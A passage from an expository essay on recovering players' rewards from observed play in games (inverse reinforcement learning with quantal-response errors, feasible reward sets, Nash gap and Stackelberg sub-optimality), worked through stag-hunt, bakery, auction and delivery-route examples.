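# Recovering the rewards of imperfectly rational players from their observed play, and when the recovered reward can be relied on

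## Games, imperfect rationality and three meanings of recovering a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a number for each outcome, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave two uses for the inverse problem. A machine could learn a skill by watching an expert, and a scientist could find out which reward a natural system is optimising.

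Many agents whose rewards are worth knowing, such as attackers probing a computer network, drivers on a busy road and poachers in a wildlife reserve, act among others with rewards of their own. What such an agent does depends on both its own reward and what the others do, so a record of its behaviour mixes the two. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) note that a reward can therefore fit a player's behaviour against one opponent perfectly and still fail to predict how the player responds when the opponent changes strategy. Real players also make errors, so an observer has to decide how much of the record to attribute to the player's reward and how much to mistakes.

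### A game on one table

A bakery and a café are on the same street. Each day the bakery decides whether to sell coffee and the café decides whether to bake bread. In each cell below, the bakery's reward comes first and the café's second.

| | Café bakes bread | Café bakes no bread |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery sells coffee | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bakery sells no coffee | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The numbers are made up but coherent. Selling coffee raises the bakery's reward by 1 whatever the café does, and the café's selling bread lowers it by 2. Baking is worth the trouble for the café only when the bakery has taken some of its coffee trade.

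A two-player game consists of a list of actions for each player and a reward for each player, written r₁(a, b) and r₂(a, b), where a is the first player's action and b the second's. A policy is a player's set of probabilities over its actions. Write μ for the bakery's policy and ν for the café's. Player i's average reward is then

J_i(μ, ν) = Σ μ(a) ν(b) r_i(a, b), summed over all pairs of actions.

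If the bakery sells coffee on half of all days and the café always bakes, the bakery averages 1.5.

A best response is a policy that gives a player the highest average reward against a given policy of the other player. The bakery's best response is to sell coffee, whatever the café does. The café's best response is to bake if the bakery sells coffee on more than half of all days, and not to bake if it sells coffee on fewer than half. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone. This game has exactly one, in which the bakery sells coffee and the café bakes, for rewards of 2 and 1. If the bakery doesn't sell coffee and the café doesn't bake, the bakery gets 3 and the café still gets 1. This is not an equilibrium, because the bakery would gain 1 by starting to sell coffee.

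### Inferring rewards, and the reward of zero

Suppose an observer has a record showing coffee and bread on sale in the street day after day, but doesn't have the table of the players' rewards. The natural approach is to assume that both players are doing the best they can and look for rewards that would make this true.

A large set of rewards can make the same observed policy optimal, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. If the reward is zero everywhere, for example, all actions are equally good and anything the players did was optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls solutions like this silly, but ruling out the zero reward still leaves many others. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. This is a sensible way to choose among them, but the behaviour gives no evidence that the agent's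 true reward has this property. A longer record of play does not help either because, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

Games add a further ambiguity, because the equilibria of one game can earn the players quite different amounts, whereas a single agent's optimal policies all earn the same. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) treats this as the fundamental difference between the multi-agent and single-agent problems. An observer who sees one equilibrium learns little about the rest of the game. For example, one observed equilibrium of a stag hunt also fits rewards that define a different kind of game.

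### Players who make errors

So far we have assumed that players are perfect maximisers, which describes people poorly. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) gives the centipede game as an example. Player A can take $4 and leave $1 for B, or pass. If A passes, B can take $8 and leave A $2, or pass in turn, and the sums keep growing for a known number of rounds. Reasoning back from the last round, A should take the money at once, and A does so in every Nash equilibrium of the game. In laboratory experiments, players take the money in fewer than one in ten decisions at that first stage. They take it more often when the potential rewards are in the thousands of dollars, though still nowhere near always, so their choices are not random either.

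A quantal response is a model of this middle ground. Better actions are more likely, worse ones still occur, and costly errors are rarer than cheap ones. In its usual form, which machine-learning researchers call softmax and economists call logit, a player facing an opponent policy μ first works out the average reward of each of its own actions b,

r̄₂(b) = Σ μ(a) r₂(a, b), summed over the opponent's actions a,

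and then chooses b with probability

ν(b) = exp(η r̄₂(b)) / Σ exp(η r̄₂(b′)), where the sum runs over all of its actions b′.

The number η is the inverse temperature. At η = 0 every action is equally likely, and as η grows the rule approaches a strict best response.

The café on a street where the bakery always sells coffee earns 1 if it bakes and 0 if it doesn't, a gap of 1. With two actions, only the gap matters, and the formula for the probability of baking reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−η × gap)). The café bakes with probability 0.52 at η = 0.1, 0.88 at η = 2 and 0.99995 at η = 10.

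Errors are most informative when they are neither very rare nor nearly as common as the right choice. A café with η = 10 fails to bake about once in 22,000 days, so an observer with a year of records will almost certainly see no errors and can conclude only that the gap is large. At η = 0.1, the observer needs about 1,500 days of records to distinguish the café's slight preference from sampling noise.

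Why exponentials? One justification treats the café as maximising something slightly different from reward. Entropy, H(ν) = −Σ ν(b) log ν(b), measures how spread out a policy is: it is 0 for a player who always does the same thing and log 2, about 0.69, for an even choice between two actions. Suppose the player maximises

Σ ν(b) r̄₂(b) + H(ν)/η

over all policies whose probabilities sum to 1. Attach a multiplier κ to that constraint and differentiate with respect to ν(b). At the maximum,

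r̄₂(b) − (log ν(b) + 1)/η − κ = 0,

which rearranges to ν(b) = exp(η r̄₂(b)) × exp(−1 − ηκ). The last factor is the same for every action, so ν(b) is proportional to exp(η r̄₂(b)), and making the probabilities sum to 1 gives the softmax rule. Entropy is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum. For the café at η = 2, always baking scores 1.00 on the combined objective, an even split scores 0.85, and the softmax policy of 0.88 scores 1.06. A small η puts a heavy weight on entropy, which is why it produces near-random play.

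The other justification assumes that rewards include random disturbances that the player sees and the observer does not. In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) add a disturbance to the reward of each action and let the player choose whichever action then looks best. If the disturbances are independent draws from the same extreme-value distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the choice probabilities are exactly softmax, and η is the reciprocal of the disturbances' scale.

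The two derivations give the same frequencies but describe the player differently. Liu and Maccheroni (2023), in *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations*, distinguish a population of fully rational individuals, each with private circumstances, from a player with one fixed reward who sometimes errs. This distinction affects what a recovered reward means. On the population reading, it describes a representative member, and the apparent errors are choices that other members had good reasons to make.

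### When both players err

The café's choice depends on the bakery's policy, so if both players respond noisily, each is responding to the other's noisy policy. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) applied models of noisy choice that statisticians already used for individuals to normal-form games, which are games that a table like the one above describes completely. Their quantal response equilibrium is a set of policies in which every player gives a quantal response to what the others actually do. They proved that one always exists, showed that the logit version approaches Nash equilibria as the errors vanish, and fitted the model to laboratory data by maximum likelihood.

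On the street, when η = 2 for both players, the bakery sells coffee on 88% of days in equilibrium, because coffee is always worth 1 more to it. Since the bakery doesn't sell coffee every day, the café's average gain from baking falls from 1 to 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76, and the café bakes on 82% of days instead of 88%. An observer who ignored the bakery's lapses would attribute that whole drop to the café's own reward. The correction is modest in this game, but in other games such feedback can move the equilibrium far from Nash. Goeree and colleagues report that in some versions of the traveler's dilemma, the Nash equilibrium is at the bottom of the range of possible claims, while the logit equilibrium puts nearly all its weight at the top.

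*On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) showed that quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any distribution of behaviour in any normal-form game unless the analyst restricts the shocks further. A construction from the 2005 paper by Goeree, Holt and Palfrey shows this with a single player. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another is worth 2. The better action has no shock, and the worse one has a shock of +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. The shock averages zero, yet the player chooses the worse action nine times in ten.

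The 2018 primer replies that independent and identically distributed shocks restore sharp predictions, and that virtually all applied work assumes them. This seems right as a defence of the theory's testability. It is less reassuring for anyone inferring rewards, because the recovered reward depends as much on the assumed form of the errors as on the data. If a player chooses the worse action nine times in ten, an observer who wrongly assumes softmax will infer that it is the better one.

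### What recovering a reward can mean

Researchers use the phrase for at least three different achievements, and a method can succeed at one while failing at another.

Exact recovery means finding the reward, apart from changes that never affect choice. The café's reward has four numbers. Adding 5 to both of its numbers in the top row doesn't change its responses, because it receives the 5 whether or not it bakes. The same is true of the bottom row. The café's response to the bakery therefore depends on only two quantities, the gain from baking when the bakery sells coffee (+1) and the gain from baking when it does not (−1). Exact recovery means learning both. In games with many steps, certain shifts of reward between states also have no effect on choice.

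Softmax errors make part of this possible. If the observer knows η, the difference in average reward between two actions equals the log of the ratio of their choice frequencies, divided by η. For the café that bakes on 88% of days at η = 2, the difference is log(0.88/0.12)/2, or about 1. If the café were a perfect maximiser and baked every day, the observer would learn only that the average reward from baking was at least as high as from not baking. An observer with the right model of players' errors can therefore learn more from imperfect play than from perfect play. Cao and colleagues similarly used entropy regularisation, which adds an entropy term to the objective, to determine what behaviour can reveal about a single agent's reward.

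Set recovery gives up on naming one reward and asks for all of those that fit. The feasible reward set contains every reward under which the observed play is what the assumed kind of player would do. For Nash players, it is every combination of rewards such that no player could gain by deviating alone from the observed policies. For a softmax follower, Bergerault and colleagues write it as

R₂(μ, ν) = { r̃₂ : the softmax response to μ under r̃₂ is ν }.

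When the bakery always sells coffee, the set for a perfectly rational café contains every reward that makes baking at least as good as not baking in the top row. The set for the softmax café contains only rewards where the gap between the two is exactly 1. Neither set restricts the rewards in the bottom row.

Freihaut and Ramponi set two requirements for an estimated set of rewards. First, every reward in the true set must have a counterpart in the estimated set that leads to nearly equilibrium play in the real game. Because an analyst could meet this requirement by returning every possible reward, each reward in the estimated set must also have a counterpart in the true set. An estimated set that meets both requirements faithfully represents what the data leave open, but anyone who has to act must still choose a reward from it without guidance from the requirements.

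The remaining aim is to recover a reward good enough to act on. Abbeel and Ng pursued a similar aim for a single agent in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm finds a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. In a game, a policy's performance also depends on how the other players behave. Bergerault and colleagues address this with strategic identifiability, which requires the observations to be sufficient for choosing a reward whose optimal policy is also close to optimal under the true reward when the other player is free to respond.

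### Two tests of a policy in use

The usual yardstick in games is built from regret, the amount a player could gain by switching policy while the other player's policy stays put:

Reg₁(μ, ν) = max over μ′ of J₁(μ′, ν) − J₁(μ, ν)

Reg₂(μ, ν) = max over ν′ of J₂(μ, ν′) − J₂(μ, ν)

The Nash gap is the larger of the two,

NashGap(μ, ν) = max { Reg₁(μ, ν), Reg₂(μ, ν) }.

It is zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi use the same quantity for games with any number of players and many steps, defining it as the largest gain available to any player.

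The alternative comes from Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower sees it and responds. Write ν*(μ) for the follower's response to μ. The leader's Stackelberg sub-optimality is

SubOpt(μ) = max over μ′ of J₁(μ′, ν*(μ′)) − J₁(μ, ν*(μ)).

The two formulas differ only in ν, which is the same on both sides of the minus sign in the leader's regret but changes with μ′ in the sub-optimality. The sub-optimality therefore compares what the leader gets now with what it would get after the follower had reacted to a new policy. Regret leaves out that reaction, which is why Bergerault and colleagues call it "oblivious". They still see two proper uses for it, as a guarantee when the other players really will not adapt and as a measure of a starting point for further training towards an equilibrium.

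The bakery example shows how much the tests can differ. Suppose the bakery commits to selling coffee every day and, for now, that the café is perfectly rational and bakes. Neither player can gain by deviating alone, so the Nash gap is 0. But if the bakery committed to selling coffee on slightly fewer than half of all days, the café would stop baking and the bakery would average nearly 3.5 instead of 2, so the sub-optimality of its equilibrium policy is about 1.5.

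If the café chooses by softmax, the answer depends on η. In the table below, the bakery's reference policy is to always sell coffee, and the café plays its softmax response.

| η of the café | Nash gap | Bakery's average reward | Best commitment (share of days with coffee) | Average reward at the best commitment | Stackelberg sub-optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 2.95 | 100% | 2.95 | 0 |
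| 2 | 0.12 | 2.24 | 6% | 2.77 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 2.00 | 32% | 3.27 | 1.27 |

As the café becomes more rational, the Nash gap shrinks towards zero and the sub-optimality grows. The gap comes entirely from the café's mistakes, because the bakery never gains by dropping coffee if the café's strategy stays fixed. A nearly random café is not worth influencing, so the bakery may as well sell coffee every day, but it gains by holding back on coffee if the café is highly rational.

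To test a recovered reward, the analyst computes the leader's best policy as if that reward were true and measures the policy's sub-optimality under the follower's real reward. Suppose the bakery knows its own reward and that η = 2, but has to estimate the café's reward. If it estimates 0.9 instead of the true 1 in both of the cells where the café does well, it will sell coffee on 5.3% of days instead of 5.9% and lose less than a thousandth of a unit. If it adds 5 to both of the café's rewards in one row, it loses nothing. But if it concludes that the café gains 1 from baking whether or not the bakery sells coffee, it will see no reason to limit its coffee sales, so it will sell coffee every day and lose 0.53. That last reward predicts the café's behaviour perfectly as long as the bakery sells coffee every day. Bergerault and colleagues turn this obstacle into a general impossibility result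 for learning from one fixed policy.

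## A stag hunt observed at a single equilibrium

The observer could not determine the café's rewards on days without coffee because they never saw such a day. Freihaut and Ramponi show that perfectly rational players leave the same kind of gap in both players' rewards. One of their examples is the stag hunt. Two hunters, Ada and Ben, each choose between stag and hare. Catching a stag takes both of them. Either can catch hares alone, but they get in each other's way if both try. The numbers below are the rewards in one instance of the game, with Ada's first.

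| | Ben hunts stag | Ben hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Ada hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Ada hunts hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This game has two pure equilibria, in which neither player randomises. If both hunt stag, each gets 4 and would get 3 by switching alone. If both hunt hare, each gets 2 and would get 0 by switching alone.

### What one equilibrium determines

Suppose an observer who doesn't have this table sees Ada and Ben hunt stag together every time. Ada's only deviation is to hunt hare while Ben still hunts stag, and Ben's is the mirror image, so one inequality per player defines the feasible reward set:

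r₁(Stag, Stag) ≥ r₁(Hare, Stag)

r₂(Stag, Stag) ≥ r₂(Stag, Hare)

Only four of the table's eight numbers appear here. The other four are what each hunter gets when the partner hunts hare, and they can take any value. Larger games leave even more numbers unconstrained. If each player has ten actions, the two reward tables hold 200 numbers, and one observed pure equilibrium constrains 20 of them.

Freihaut and Ramponi give two examples of rewards that satisfy both inequalities. In the first, which I call the always-stag table, hunting stag is better whatever the partner does.

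| Always-stag table | Ben hunts stag | Ben hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Ada hunts stag | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Ada hunts hare | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

The recovered table no longer has an equilibrium in which both hunt hare. This doesn't harm a planner who chooses policies for both hunters, because the only equilibrium left is the one they already play. But a hunter who relies on the table with a new partner can do badly. If the partner hunts hare, the table gives stag a higher reward than hare (0 against −1), while in the real game stag earns 0 and hare earns 2.

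The other example, the tied table, adds equilibria.

| Tied table | Ben hunts stag | Ben hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Ada hunts stag | 2, 2 | −1, 2 |
| Ada hunts hare | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

Here (Hare, Stag) is an equilibrium. Ada gets 2 and would still get 2 if she switched to stag, while Ben gets −1 and would get −10 if he switched to hare. By symmetry, (Stag, Hare) is an equilibrium too. Neither is an equilibrium of the real game, where each hunter always does best by matching the other.

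Suppose a planner trusts the tied table and uses an algorithm to find an equilibrium. The algorithm may return (Hare, Stag). In the real game Ada then gets 3 and could get 4 by switching, while Ben gets 0 and could get 2, so the Nash gap is 2. If the algorithm picks at random among the table's three pure equilibria, the average gap is 4/3. A planner who chose the equilibrium with the highest total reward would pick (Stag, Stag) and lose nothing, so the loss depends on both the table and how the planner selects an equilibrium.

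The new equilibria in this example depend on exact ties. For (Hare, Stag) to be an equilibrium, Ada must not lose by hunting hare while Ben hunts stag. The observation already implies that she doesn't gain, so her rewards for hare and stag must be equal when Ben hunts stag. In a February 2025 draft, Freihaut and Ramponi defined the feasible set with a strict inequality, which would rule out the tied table. The conference version allows equality.

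Requiring strict inequalities would not solve the problem in general. In the bakery and café game, the only equilibrium is for the bakery to sell coffee and the café to sell bread. Raising the bakery's reward when neither extra is on sale from 3 to 5 preserves that equilibrium but makes selling neither a second one, with no ties anywhere. In the real game, the bakery would gain 1 by switching away from that second outcome. An observed pure equilibrium constrains rewards only in its own row and column, so any cell outside them can become an equilibrium under a feasible reward.

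### Why a single decision-maker is safer

A lone hunter seen choosing stag gives the observer one inequality, r(Stag) ≥ r(Hare), and there are no other payoff cells to get wrong. Freihaut and Ramponi attribute the difference between this case and the game to the fact that all of a single agent's optimal policies have the same value, so it doesn't matter which one the agent used. In the stag hunt game, it matters which equilibrium the hunters play, because one is worth 4 to each hunter and the other is worth 2.

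A single agent's recovered reward can also mislead a planner, because two policies that tie under it can differ greatly under the true reward. A constant reward, for example, makes every policy tie. But if the recovered reward has no ties, the observed policy is its only optimal one, so a planner working in the same environment will choose correctly even if the rest of the reward is wrong. The altered bakery game, by contrast, misleads a planner even though it has no ties.

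### Games with many steps

In a Markov game, the players act repeatedly, and their joint actions affect both their rewards and the state they face next. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of a reward t steps ahead to γᵗ. For a pure equilibrium of such a game, Freihaut and Ramponi write the rewards in the feasible set as

rᵢ(s, a) = −Aᵢ(s, a) × 1{only i deviates} + Vᵢ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′).

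Here s is the state, a lists every player's action, and the sum runs over possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities P. Vᵢ(s) is the discounted total reward that player i expects from state s onwards if everyone follows the observed policies. The final term is the discounted average of Vᵢ over the next states. Together, the two V terms give the immediate reward that would make the player's expected total equal Vᵢ(s). Changing V moves reward between states without affecting anyone's choices. Aᵢ is a penalty of zero or more. The indicator 1{…} equals 1 when player i takes an action it never takes in equilibrium while every other player takes an action they do take in equilibrium, and 0 otherwise.

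This formula is too narrow to describe the whole set, although Freihaut and Ramponi state it as a complete description. When another player deviates from the observed actions, the indicator is 0 and the formula fixes player i's reward, even though the observation contains no information about it. In the one-step stag hunt, Ada would have to earn as much when Ben hunts hare as when they both hunt stag. That excludes the real rewards and both example tables. The fix is to add a term that can take any value when another player deviates and is zero otherwise.

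If the players are a team with one shared reward, *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats their joint policy as the optimal policy of a single decision-maker, so the penalty covers every joint action the team doesn't take. This constrains far more of the table, but it assumes that the team has found the best joint action. If Ada and Ben had settled on hare, the recovered reward would make hunting hare together at least as good as hunting stag together, which is false.

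How much data does it take to learn the set? Freihaut and Ramponi assume a simulator in which the observer can try any joint action in any state and see which state follows. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples they need is of order

γ² R² |S| × (|A₁| × |A₂| × … × |Aₙ|) / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²),

where R bounds the size of the rewards, |S| is the number of states, |Aᵢ| is the number of actions available to player i, and ε is the tolerated error, measured by the Nash gap. The product of the action counts is the expensive part. Two players with ten actions each have 100 joint actions, and six such players have a million. Halving ε quadruples the requirement, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by about 10,000.

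Nearly all of this effort goes into learning how the state changes. Because the equilibrium is pure, observing each player's action once in each state reveals the policies. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) addresses the harder case of players who randomise, where the observer must estimate the probabilities of their actions. The stag hunt has no next state to learn about, so a single observation of (Stag, Stag) gives the observer the whole feasible set, and further observations would not exclude the tied table.

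The loss from a badly chosen equilibrium can also be far larger when the game lasts many steps. Freihaut and Ramponi construct a game in which two players choose once between two actions, and that choice fixes their rewards at every later step. If they match, they get 2 or 3 immediately and 1 at every later step. If they don't match, they get 0 forever. The observer sees them match on the first action. One feasible reward assigns 1 per step to the state that follows a mismatch, which makes both mismatches equilibria. At γ = 0.99, a planner who selects one of them incurs a Nash gap of 101 or 102 in the real game. In general the gap is of order 1/(1 − γ). No player's discounted total can exceed that order, so the loss is about as large as it could be.

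The proposition attributes this danger to any algorithm that returns a non-constant feasible reward. The proof shows only that such an algorithm could return a harmful reward, because the harmful reward in it was chosen by hand. An algorithm could also give each player 1 for taking its observed action and 0 for anything else. This reward is feasible, and its only equilibrium is the observed one, which has a Nash gap of 0 in the real game. So feasibility alone does not make a reward safe, but a planner can choose safely from the feasible set by rewarding each player for copying its observed action.

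A reward for copying recommends the same behaviour no matter what changes. Freihaut and Ramponi tested the alternative in a small simulation in which two agents cross a three-by-three grid to reach their goals. They recovered the feasible set of rewards from equilibrium play, selected one that favoured the observed policies by a wide margin, and compared it with copying the policies directly. Copying did better at first in the original grid. After they added an obstacle, the copied policy left one agent unable to reach its goal, while the recovered reward still led to good play given enough samples. This is decent evidence that a reward recovered from a single equilibrium can carry over to a new environment, though the experiment changed only how the agents could move and did not test them with new partners.

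### Rewards that survive a change of partner

Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already studied what happens when the partner changes. For each player, their method fixes the other players' policies at the observed ones and solves an ordinary single-agent problem, so it never has to compute an equilibrium. In one-step games with N players, if the observed play was an exact equilibrium and each single-agent solution is accurate to within ε, then policies that are optimal under the learned rewards are guaranteed to be within 2Nε of an equilibrium under the true rewards.

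However, the learned rewards do not depend on what the other players do. Ada's learned reward would be higher for stag than for hare, whatever the other hunter does. Fu and colleagues compare this to recovering a single row of a player's reward table, the row for the opponent's observed action.

They demonstrate the consequences in the game of chicken. Two drivers approach a junction. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 1 and the second gets −1. If both swerve they get 0, and if both go straight they crash and get −10 each. From an equilibrium in which one driver swerves, the method learned that this driver gets 0.255 for swerving and −0.245 for going straight, whatever the other does. For the other driver it learned −0.233 for swerving and 0.267 for going straight. These rewards reproduce the observed behaviour perfectly but omit the conflict between the drivers. If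 the driver who went straight meets another who does the same, the learned reward still favours going straight, which gives −10, over swerving, which gives −1.

To measure whether a recovered reward reflects an understanding of the game, Fu and colleagues define player-agnostic rationality. An estimated reward r̂ meets the standard at tolerance ε if

| max over πᵢ of r̂ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − max over πᵢ of rᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) | < ε

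for every player i and for all policies π₋ᵢ of the other players. In words, the most a player could earn against any opponents must be nearly the same under the estimated and true rewards. On the stag hunt with the numbers above, the always-stag table is off by 2 and the tied table by 3.

I think the measure addresses the right question but scores the answer oddly, because it compares the amounts players could earn rather than the actions that would earn them. Adding 2 to every entry of the always-stag table changes nobody's choices, but it cuts the error from 2 to 2/3. Under the shifted table, stag is still the best response to a partner who hunts hare.

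One way to meet the standard is to narrow the class of possible rewards until only one fits the behaviour. Auctions suit this approach because their rules determine almost everything except how much each bidder values the item. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. A bidder with value v who bids b therefore earns v − b with probability w(b), the chance that b wins. Setting the derivative of (v − b)w(b) to zero gives

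v = b + w(b)/w′(b).

An observer who sees enough bids can estimate everything on the right-hand side. If there is one rival, whose bids are spread evenly between 0 and 100, then w(b) = b/100 and v = 2b, so a bidder who bids 30 has a value of 60. A small change in value changes the bid, but Ada would still hunt stag if she liked it slightly more or less.

Fu and colleagues simulated auctions with four bidders in first-price, second-price and generalised second-price formats, the last of which search engines use to sell advertising slots. Their estimates of the bidders' average valuations approached the true ones in all three. In the first-price auction, they then lowered the average valuations of three bidders and measured how much the fourth earned once everyone had adjusted.

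| What the bidder relies on | Payoff, original rivals | Payoff, weaker rivals |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Recovered valuation | 0.252 | 0.458 |
| Recovered neural-network reward | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Copied bidding policy | 0.208 | 0.386 |

Against the weaker rivals, bidding with the recovered valuation earned 99% as much as bidding with the true reward. The neural network, which could represent many rewards, earned 79%, down from 87% against the original rivals. Copying earned 83% in the new auction and 81% in the original one, so the change of rivals doesn't explain its low score, although Fu and colleagues present it as a method that suffers in the new auction. The comparison between the valuation and the neural network is more informative, since both learned from the same behaviour. But the simulated bidders followed the same bidding model that the estimator assumed,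 so the result shows only the benefit of restricting the rewards when the restriction is correct.

### Seeing more than one equilibrium

An observer who can't restrict the rewards may be able to find more varied behaviour. Suppose Ada and Ben have also spent some seasons hunting hare together. That adds two inequalities:

r₁(Hare, Hare) ≥ r₁(Stag, Hare)

r₂(Hare, Hare) ≥ r₂(Hare, Stag)

Each of the eight numbers now appears in at least one inequality, and both example tables fail because the always-stag table would need −1 to be at least 0 and the tied table would need −10 to be at least −1. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore propose a stricter feasible set, which keeps only rewards that preserve every equilibrium of the true game. They concede that this set is hard to use, since computing even one equilibrium is intractable in general. An observer may also never see players leave the equilibrium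 they have settled on.

The two pure equilibria still don't show how confident Ada must be in Ben before stag is worth the risk. In the real game, stag earns her 1 more than hare if Ben hunts stag and 2 less if he doesn't, so she needs him to hunt stag with probability above 2/3. In a third equilibrium, both hunt stag with probability 2/3. Ada is then indifferent between her two actions, which implies that her loss from stag when Ben hunts hare is twice her gain when he hunts stag. Unless both are zero, an observer who had seen all three equilibria could work out her best response to anything Ben might do. Freihaut and Ramponi noted in their earlier draft that the mixed equilibrium is informative but that nobody can count on the players being in it. Their remedy is to study players who make mistakes and therefore take every action some of the time.

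Fu and colleagues suggest using data in which the same player, with the same reward, meets different partners. This is a weaker requirement than observing several equilibria. If Ben hunts hare out of habit and Ada responds by hunting hare, the observer learns the missing inequality for Ada without assuming that Ben is rational. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does something similar in the single-agent setting, where it intersects the constraints from several imperfect demonstrators and allows each some slack. Combining data in these ways is sound only if the reward stays the same throughout. If Ada hunted hare in a year when stags were scarce, pooling that year with the others could produce a reward that is wrong for all of them.

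Even an observer who sees all three equilibria can't tell which one the hunters prefer. Adding 5 to both of Ada's rewards in the column where Ben hunts hare, and 5 to both of Ben's in the row where Ada hunts hare, changes no best response, so no observation of rational play could detect it. The same was true of this shift in the café's rewards. But hunting hare together now appears to be worth 7 to each hunter instead of 2. A planner who believed this would move them from stag to hare. The Nash gap would be 0, but the hunters would earn half as much as before.

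## A two-player game known only from a sample of moves

Observing the two stag hunters once was enough to determine the whole feasible set because the observer knew that neither of them randomised. An observer who doesn't know this has to estimate each player's probabilities from a limited number of observed moves. In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli ask how many observations are needed.

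In their setting, two players with n actions each play the same game repeatedly. Each player draws its actions independently from a fixed probability distribution. The observer sees the actions but not the payoffs, decides when to stop watching, and then estimates the feasible reward set. Barbara and colleagues aim for the whole set so that the choice of a single reward can wait. For example, an analyst who later learns that the game is symmetric can discard every reward in the set that would make it asymmetric.

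The paper uses losses, which are rewards with the sign reversed, so the players try to minimize them. All losses lie between −1 and 1. Suppose two delivery firms, North and South, each send a van across a river every morning by either the bridge or the tunnel. The vans delay each other if they take the same route. The observer doesn't have this table of losses, which lists North's first.

| | South takes the bridge | South takes the tunnel |
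|---|---|---|
| North takes the bridge | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| North takes the tunnel | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

### The distance between two sets

An estimated set can omit rewards that belong in it or include rewards that don't. The Hausdorff distance between the estimated set and the true set accounts for both errors. It is the largest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other.

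The Hausdorff distance between {0, 1} and {0, 1, 5} is 4, because 5 is 4 away from 1, the nearest member of the smaller set. Both members of the smaller set are also in the larger one, so their distances to it are 0.

Barbara and colleagues require the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated sets to be below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Each member of these sets is a pair of loss tables, and the distance between two pairs is the largest difference in any entry. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, then in at least 95% of samples every pair in either set must have a counterpart in the other that differs by less than 0.1 in every entry. Freihaut and Ramponi's two requirements for an estimated set have the same two-way form, but they measure error by the Nash gap.

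### A route that a van almost never takes

Suppose South takes the bridge every morning and North takes the tunnel, which is an equilibrium. Write L(bridge) and L(tunnel) for North's losses on the two routes when South is on the bridge. If North never takes the bridge, its feasible losses satisfy

L(tunnel) ≤ L(bridge).

If North takes the bridge with any probability π above zero, however small, they must satisfy

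L(tunnel) = L(bridge).

The equality follows from perfect rationality. If the tunnel were even slightly better, North could lower its average loss by never taking the bridge.

These two conditions allow very different tables. The inequality permits a loss of 1 on the bridge and −1 in the tunnel. The nearest table that satisfies the equality has 0 for both, so it differs by 1 in each of the two entries. The two feasible sets are therefore at least 1 apart for every π, and no estimate can be closer than 0.5 to both.

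The records, on the other hand, become harder and harder to tell apart as π shrinks. If North takes the bridge on one morning in a thousand, there is a 37% chance that it won't do so in the first thousand mornings. Barbara and colleagues prove that, even if North really never takes the bridge, the average number of rounds an observer needs is at least

log(1/(4δ)) / log(1/(1 − π)).

For δ = 0.05, this is about 1,600 rounds when π is one in a thousand and 1.6 million when π is one in a million. The observer must allow for every possible π, so no finite number of rounds is enough, and the feasible set of an exact equilibrium cannot be learned in general. Softmax players avoid this problem because they use every action with positive probability. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) proves that an estimate of their feasible set converges to the true one as the sample grows.

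### When no action in use is very rare

One remedy is to assume that players use each action either never or with probability at least π_min, a number the observer knows. Barbara and colleagues then show that, in the worst case, the observer needs a number of rounds of order at least

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π_min)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε².

The part with π_min reflects the rounds needed to find out which actions the players use. If a player takes an action with probability π_min, the chance that it never appears in m rounds is (1 − π_min)ᵐ. When π_min = 0.01, the observer needs 299 rounds to bring this chance below 5%.

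The part with ε² comes from estimating how often the players use those actions. Suppose each van takes each route on half of all mornings, which is another equilibrium of the game. South then loses 0.5 on average whichever route it takes, so its true losses are feasible. If North took the bridge on 52% of mornings instead, South would lose 0.52 on the bridge and 0.48 in the tunnel, and at least one entry in its table would have to change by 0.02 or more to make it indifferent again. An observer who wants an accuracy of 0.01 must therefore distinguish 50% from 52%, which takes at least about 1,000 rounds at δ = 0.05. The ε is squared because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds. The n appears because players with more actions have more frequencies to estimate.

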